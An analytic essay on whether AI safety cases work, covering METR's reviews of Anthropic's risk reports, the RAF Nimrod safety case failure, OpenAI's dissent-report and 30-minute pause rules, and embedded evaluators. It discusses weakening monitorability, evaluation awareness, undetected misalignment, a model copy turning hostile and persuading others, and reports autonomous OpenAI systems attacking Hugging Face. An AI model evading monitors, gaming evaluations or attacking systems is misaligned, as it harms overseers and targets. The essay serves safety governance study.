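Developers can turn next to control arguments, which depend on monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Control arguments may still work, but developers can't count on them to grow stronger as inability arguments fail.

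### What outsiders can see

The DeepMind reviewers worked from a published paper, while METR's reviewers had a fuller document, the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examine Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. They relied only on the internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

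METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and that evidence will no longer apply once models become more capable.

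The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view, because readers cannot correct for omissions they don't know about. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their security, and nothing in the review implies that Anthropic meant to mislead.

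There was a larger gap between the published conclusions and the public evidence in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say so, and the report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

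METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders with access to private data can evidently reach different conclusions from the developer, but everyone else has to trust those outsiders, much as they previously had to trust the company.

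Barrett and colleagues propose a reasonable minimum for confidential evidence. The developer should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. METR's table partly meets this standard, and newer schemes give evaluators more access inside the companies. Even full access has limits, since a developer may not know the state of its own safeguards. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. A reviewer who relied on the company's description of its filters during those months would have made the same mistake.

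### Can better arguments close the gap?

Some supporters of safety cases reply that a developer can state how confident it is instead of claiming certainty. Stephen Barrett, who supervised the DeepMind review, had tried this with other colleagues in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025). They applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it hard to put defensible numbers on their confidence, though trying helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who give probabilities and then revise them in light of one another's reasons. They also suggested a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

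This helps with honesty and setting priorities, but it can't supply missing evidence. A panel of language models may give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Two members of the 2026 review had a similar experience when they weighed the DeepMind evidence using confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

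When a safety case claims that a risk is very small, doubt about the argument may matter far more than the risk figure. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its argument that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. There is then a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case it gives no information about how large the risk is. Whoever accepts the residual risk should see both the one-in-a-million figure and the developer's confidence in the argument for it.

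Several independent lines of evidence can support a stronger safety claim than one. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, adding a second test that dangerous models also pass 10% of the time would cut the chance that the model is dangerous from 1.2% to about 0.1%, provided the two tests err independently. If the same dangerous models pass both tests, the second test barely reduces that chance.

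Anthropic's report relies on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" in its models, and cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It says each line of evidence makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If evaluation awareness has distorted both the current assessment and the good record of the earlier models, the combined evidence is weaker than it seems. Evidence from a model's internals or from incidents in real use would depend less on the tests, though either can mislead for other reasons.

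A developer can also narrow its claims to what the tests can show. DeepMind could have claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, and the reviewers would have called the evidence moderate. But the narrower claim leaves out how the model will behave in use, which people need to know when deciding whether to deploy it.

The narrower claim is useful if the developer limits the deployment to match it. The developer could restrict the model to one team, with the tools and oversight assumed in the tests, and rerun the tests before changing any of these. This is practical for an internal research model, but much less so for one sold to the public. It would also have answered several of the reviewers' questions about DeepMind's argument.

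## Does writing a safety case make a system safer?

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire during a routine mission over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic extinguisher, according to Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

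BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months before the crash.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

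According to Parallel Project Training's summary of Haddon-Cave's findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the duct that carried hot air between the engines. This hazard most likely killed the crew, and nobody had properly assessed or rated it.

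According to Haddon-Cave, the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying successfully for 30 years. But a good record is weak evidence against a rare failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about software, 30 years without a catastrophic fire would on its own give only about even odds of another 30. The Nimrod's record was also less clean than people assumed. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, mentions design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and several earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

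Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep the method and improve it. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown (written by the people who run the equipment), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The ministry later rejected the new name. A second Nimrod safety case was far from "document-lite". Its consultancy fees came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

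### Looking for support

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gave the best-known explanation of how this happens in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to find and interpret evidence in ways that confirm what they set out to show. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will notice the 30 good years, while an engineer asked to show how it could kill its crew will look at the hot pipe. Leveson therefore wanted engineers to start by assuming the system is unsafe and search for ways it could fail.

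Writing a safety case can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten tests would each count as plausible evidence of safety, and a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing each one. A team that chooses one test in advance will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. A team that keeps trying tests until the model passes one will wrongly clear it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). The second team may sincerely believe that the tests the model failed were badly designed.

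If only one of ten results supports the conclusion, reviewers who see all ten can correct for this, but a safety case that presents only supporting evidence omits the other nine.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little evidence on whether writing a safety case makes a system safer. Leveson complained that most writing on safety cases consisted of opinion or advice on how to prepare one, with little data on whether they work. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for them, but note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. That opinion carries some weight, but the practitioners who worked on the Nimrod wrongly believed the aircraft was safe.

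Better evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare. If an industry would average one disaster every 20 years without safety cases, and safety cases halve that rate, they raise the chance of 20 years with no disaster from about 37% to about 61%. Two decades without a disaster would therefore be only modest evidence that safety cases had helped, even with an effect this large.

Industries also tend to adopt safety cases along with other reforms. Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha, and a new regulator took over offshore safety, so nobody can credit a later fall in accidents to the safety case alone. The Nimrod's safety case failed badly, but one failure can't show how often others succeed. The argument for safety cases rests mostly on their logic and on the judgement of people who use them.

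### The objection from AI researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, thinks writing safety cases would probably harm researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they gathered evidence about the risk, including evidence of danger that outsiders could understand. He also worries that some tests will count towards a safety case if a model passes, but won't change anyone's plans if it fails.

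Joshua Clymer, the lead author of one of the founding papers, says that thinking about safety cases had the opposite effect on him. It made him take seriously the failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile and then persuade the other copies with the same argument. This led him to favour using varied models that are unlikely to share a flaw. Neither man has measured the effect on researchers in general, and both could be right, since the same method can help careful people think more clearly while giving hurried people an excuse not to think.

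Bowen and colleagues also object that under British military standards from 1997, evaluators need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". If so, a developer could stop testing at its first good result.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt and Bowen are describing paper safety. In sound practice, engineers collect evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and the Ministry of Defence has extensive guidance on managing equipment until it leaves service. They call Bowen's reading of the standard a straw man. They also point out that safety engineers have criticised bad safety cases for years. In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York attacked "shelf-ware", safety cases that people write and then leave on a shelf.

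Feakins and colleagues' account is convincing about the rules but less so about incentives. Greenblatt worries about what researchers will do when their employer wants to release a model, and a description of good practice can't show that they will follow it. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case worked under the same ministry, with an independent adviser, and recorded many of the hazards as open. That record should have prevented the failure, but nobody acted on it. Kelly's complaint about shelf-ware suggests that it was common enough to be worth attacking. Feakins and colleagues show that the method need not produce paper safety, but not what prevents it when the author benefits from a favourable answer.

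### Companies that set their own standards

AI developers benefit more directly than most from a safety case that concludes their model is safe, because a company that delays a model loses revenue while its rivals sell theirs. The company usually also writes the safety case, approves it and sets the standard it has to meet.

A company can also change the standard its safety case has to meet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its duties under Californian and EU law, likewise says the company will update it as its processes and legal requirements change. Some revision is necessary, because a standard from 2023 would miss much of what models can now do. But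 a company may relax a standard just when its next model is about to fail it. To prevent this, an outside body would have to approve the change, or at least the company would have to judge models already under review by the old rules.

Axios also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or given selected partners early access, but neither was stopping. Greenblatt doubts that any company unable to write a convincing safety case would hold back on its own. If he is right, a safety case will mostly affect how a company describes its decision.

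### Paying someone to disagree

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases during training include several protections against this. According to 卜's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team that wants to train a model writes a safety case covering the model's alignment training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring. Someone else then checks the argument for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond.

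The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each has a veto. Internal oversight bodies can read the document, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole.

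These measures are a real improvement on having one team argue for its own project. The dissent report gives someone the job Leveson wanted done, and individual vetoes let one unconvinced leader stop a run. The automatic pause may be the best of the measures because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to deliver bad news, but it works only for problems that the monitors detect.

The people with vetoes still work for the company, and employees need to feel secure enough to dissent. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they broke the company's norms and argue that the abrupt dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if those colleagues are afraid, dissent reports will become milder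 even if the procedure stays the same.

OpenAI also uses performance reviews to hold senior leaders accountable for the safety case and for how they respond to incidents. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to understate incidents in written reports, unless the company rewards people for reporting problems.

A stronger version of the dissent report would be the kind of risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend. Haddon-Cave also used the term "risk case", but only as a new name for the safety case. The outside review of Google DeepMind's argument suggests that arguing the opposite side can expose serious gaps. But a second document only helps if its writers have as much time and information as the first team, and if someone is prepared to act when they win the argument.

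### Evaluators inside the company

If disagreeing is too risky for employees, a company can bring in outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason to involve them early. In summer 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before any model was ready for release, so outsiders who tested only the finished version could not have caught it. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which they can't learn from testing the model alone.

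The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make such access credible. Evaluators should control what they publish. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The signatories also want each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

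Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

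OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, but the programme that followed in November was narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes four outside organisations with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI also redacts confidential information before the assessors publish.

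OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, voluntarily and with credible partners, but makes clear that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The restriction on conversations matters most for safety cases, because an evaluator who can only ask approved people about known problems will have trouble finding hazards that nobody wrote down.

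Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough even with full access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between AI companies, evaluation groups and the charities that fund safety research. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. This shows that the field is small and that its members may share assumptions, but not that anyone has softened a finding, and METR's October review openly criticized Anthropic's risk report. Still, a shared assumption can do damage without corruption, as it did when everyone around the Nimrod believed the aircraft was safe.

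### Has a safety case ever stopped anything?

AI companies have stopped work over safety. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also announced a new rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also put a major run on hold and that many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments.

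An attack and weak security prompted these pauses. No developer appears to have said publicly that it stopped or changed a training run or a release because a safety case failed. Safety cases may have had effects that were not made public, since a team that fixes a flaw while drafting its argument has little reason to announce it. The guidelines for training are also only a few months old. But after two years of sketches and company commitments, the lack of public examples is a fair reason to doubt that safety cases have much influence yet.

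### What could replace them

One alternative to a safety case is a fixed rule, such as the 30-minute rule. It leaves less room for persuasion, and an auditor can check from the logs whether staff obeyed it. Buhl and colleagues agree that rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to comply with. But a rule about alerts would do nothing about misbehaviour that the monitors miss, whereas a good safety case would have to explain why the monitors are likely to catch misbehaviour.

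Other critics want someone outside the company to decide whether a system is safe enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, which a dissenting employee or a visiting evaluator can't do. British nuclear operators need a safety case as well as a licence, but the regulator makes the final decision rather than the case's author. The regulator also has to be independent, unlike the Ministry of Defence, which commissioned the Nimrod's safety case, wrote part of it and flew the aircraft.

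Governments would also have to choose who does the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a frontier developer's proposed framework, suggests that with only about five leading labs, a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also identifies legal liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give the other duties force, and notes that the developer had left most of the details unwritten. Liability gives a company a reason to look for safety problems before a court does, though no company could pay the damages for the largest catastrophes.

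Greenblatt and Clymer both prefer plain risk reports for now. In a risk report, a company sets out the dangers it has found and how large it thinks they are, without having to conclude that the model is safe. Greenblatt thinks this suits a world in which companies will probably go ahead regardless of the document's contents, because readers at least learn what the risk is. Clymer adds that risk reports are less work and that a requirement for them would be easier to pass into law, since it wouldn't block development. The drawback is that a company can publish an honest report of a large risk and still release the model the same day.

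The strictest alternative is to forbid deployment unless someone can write a sound case, which is close to what Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to achieve. This would answer Greenblatt's complaint about tests that change nothing, because a failed test would block the release. It would also increase the incentive to write a persuasive document, so it makes sense only if someone other than the developer judges the case and can enforce the decision. At present, the senior leaders who hold vetoes at OpenAI are all paid by the company.
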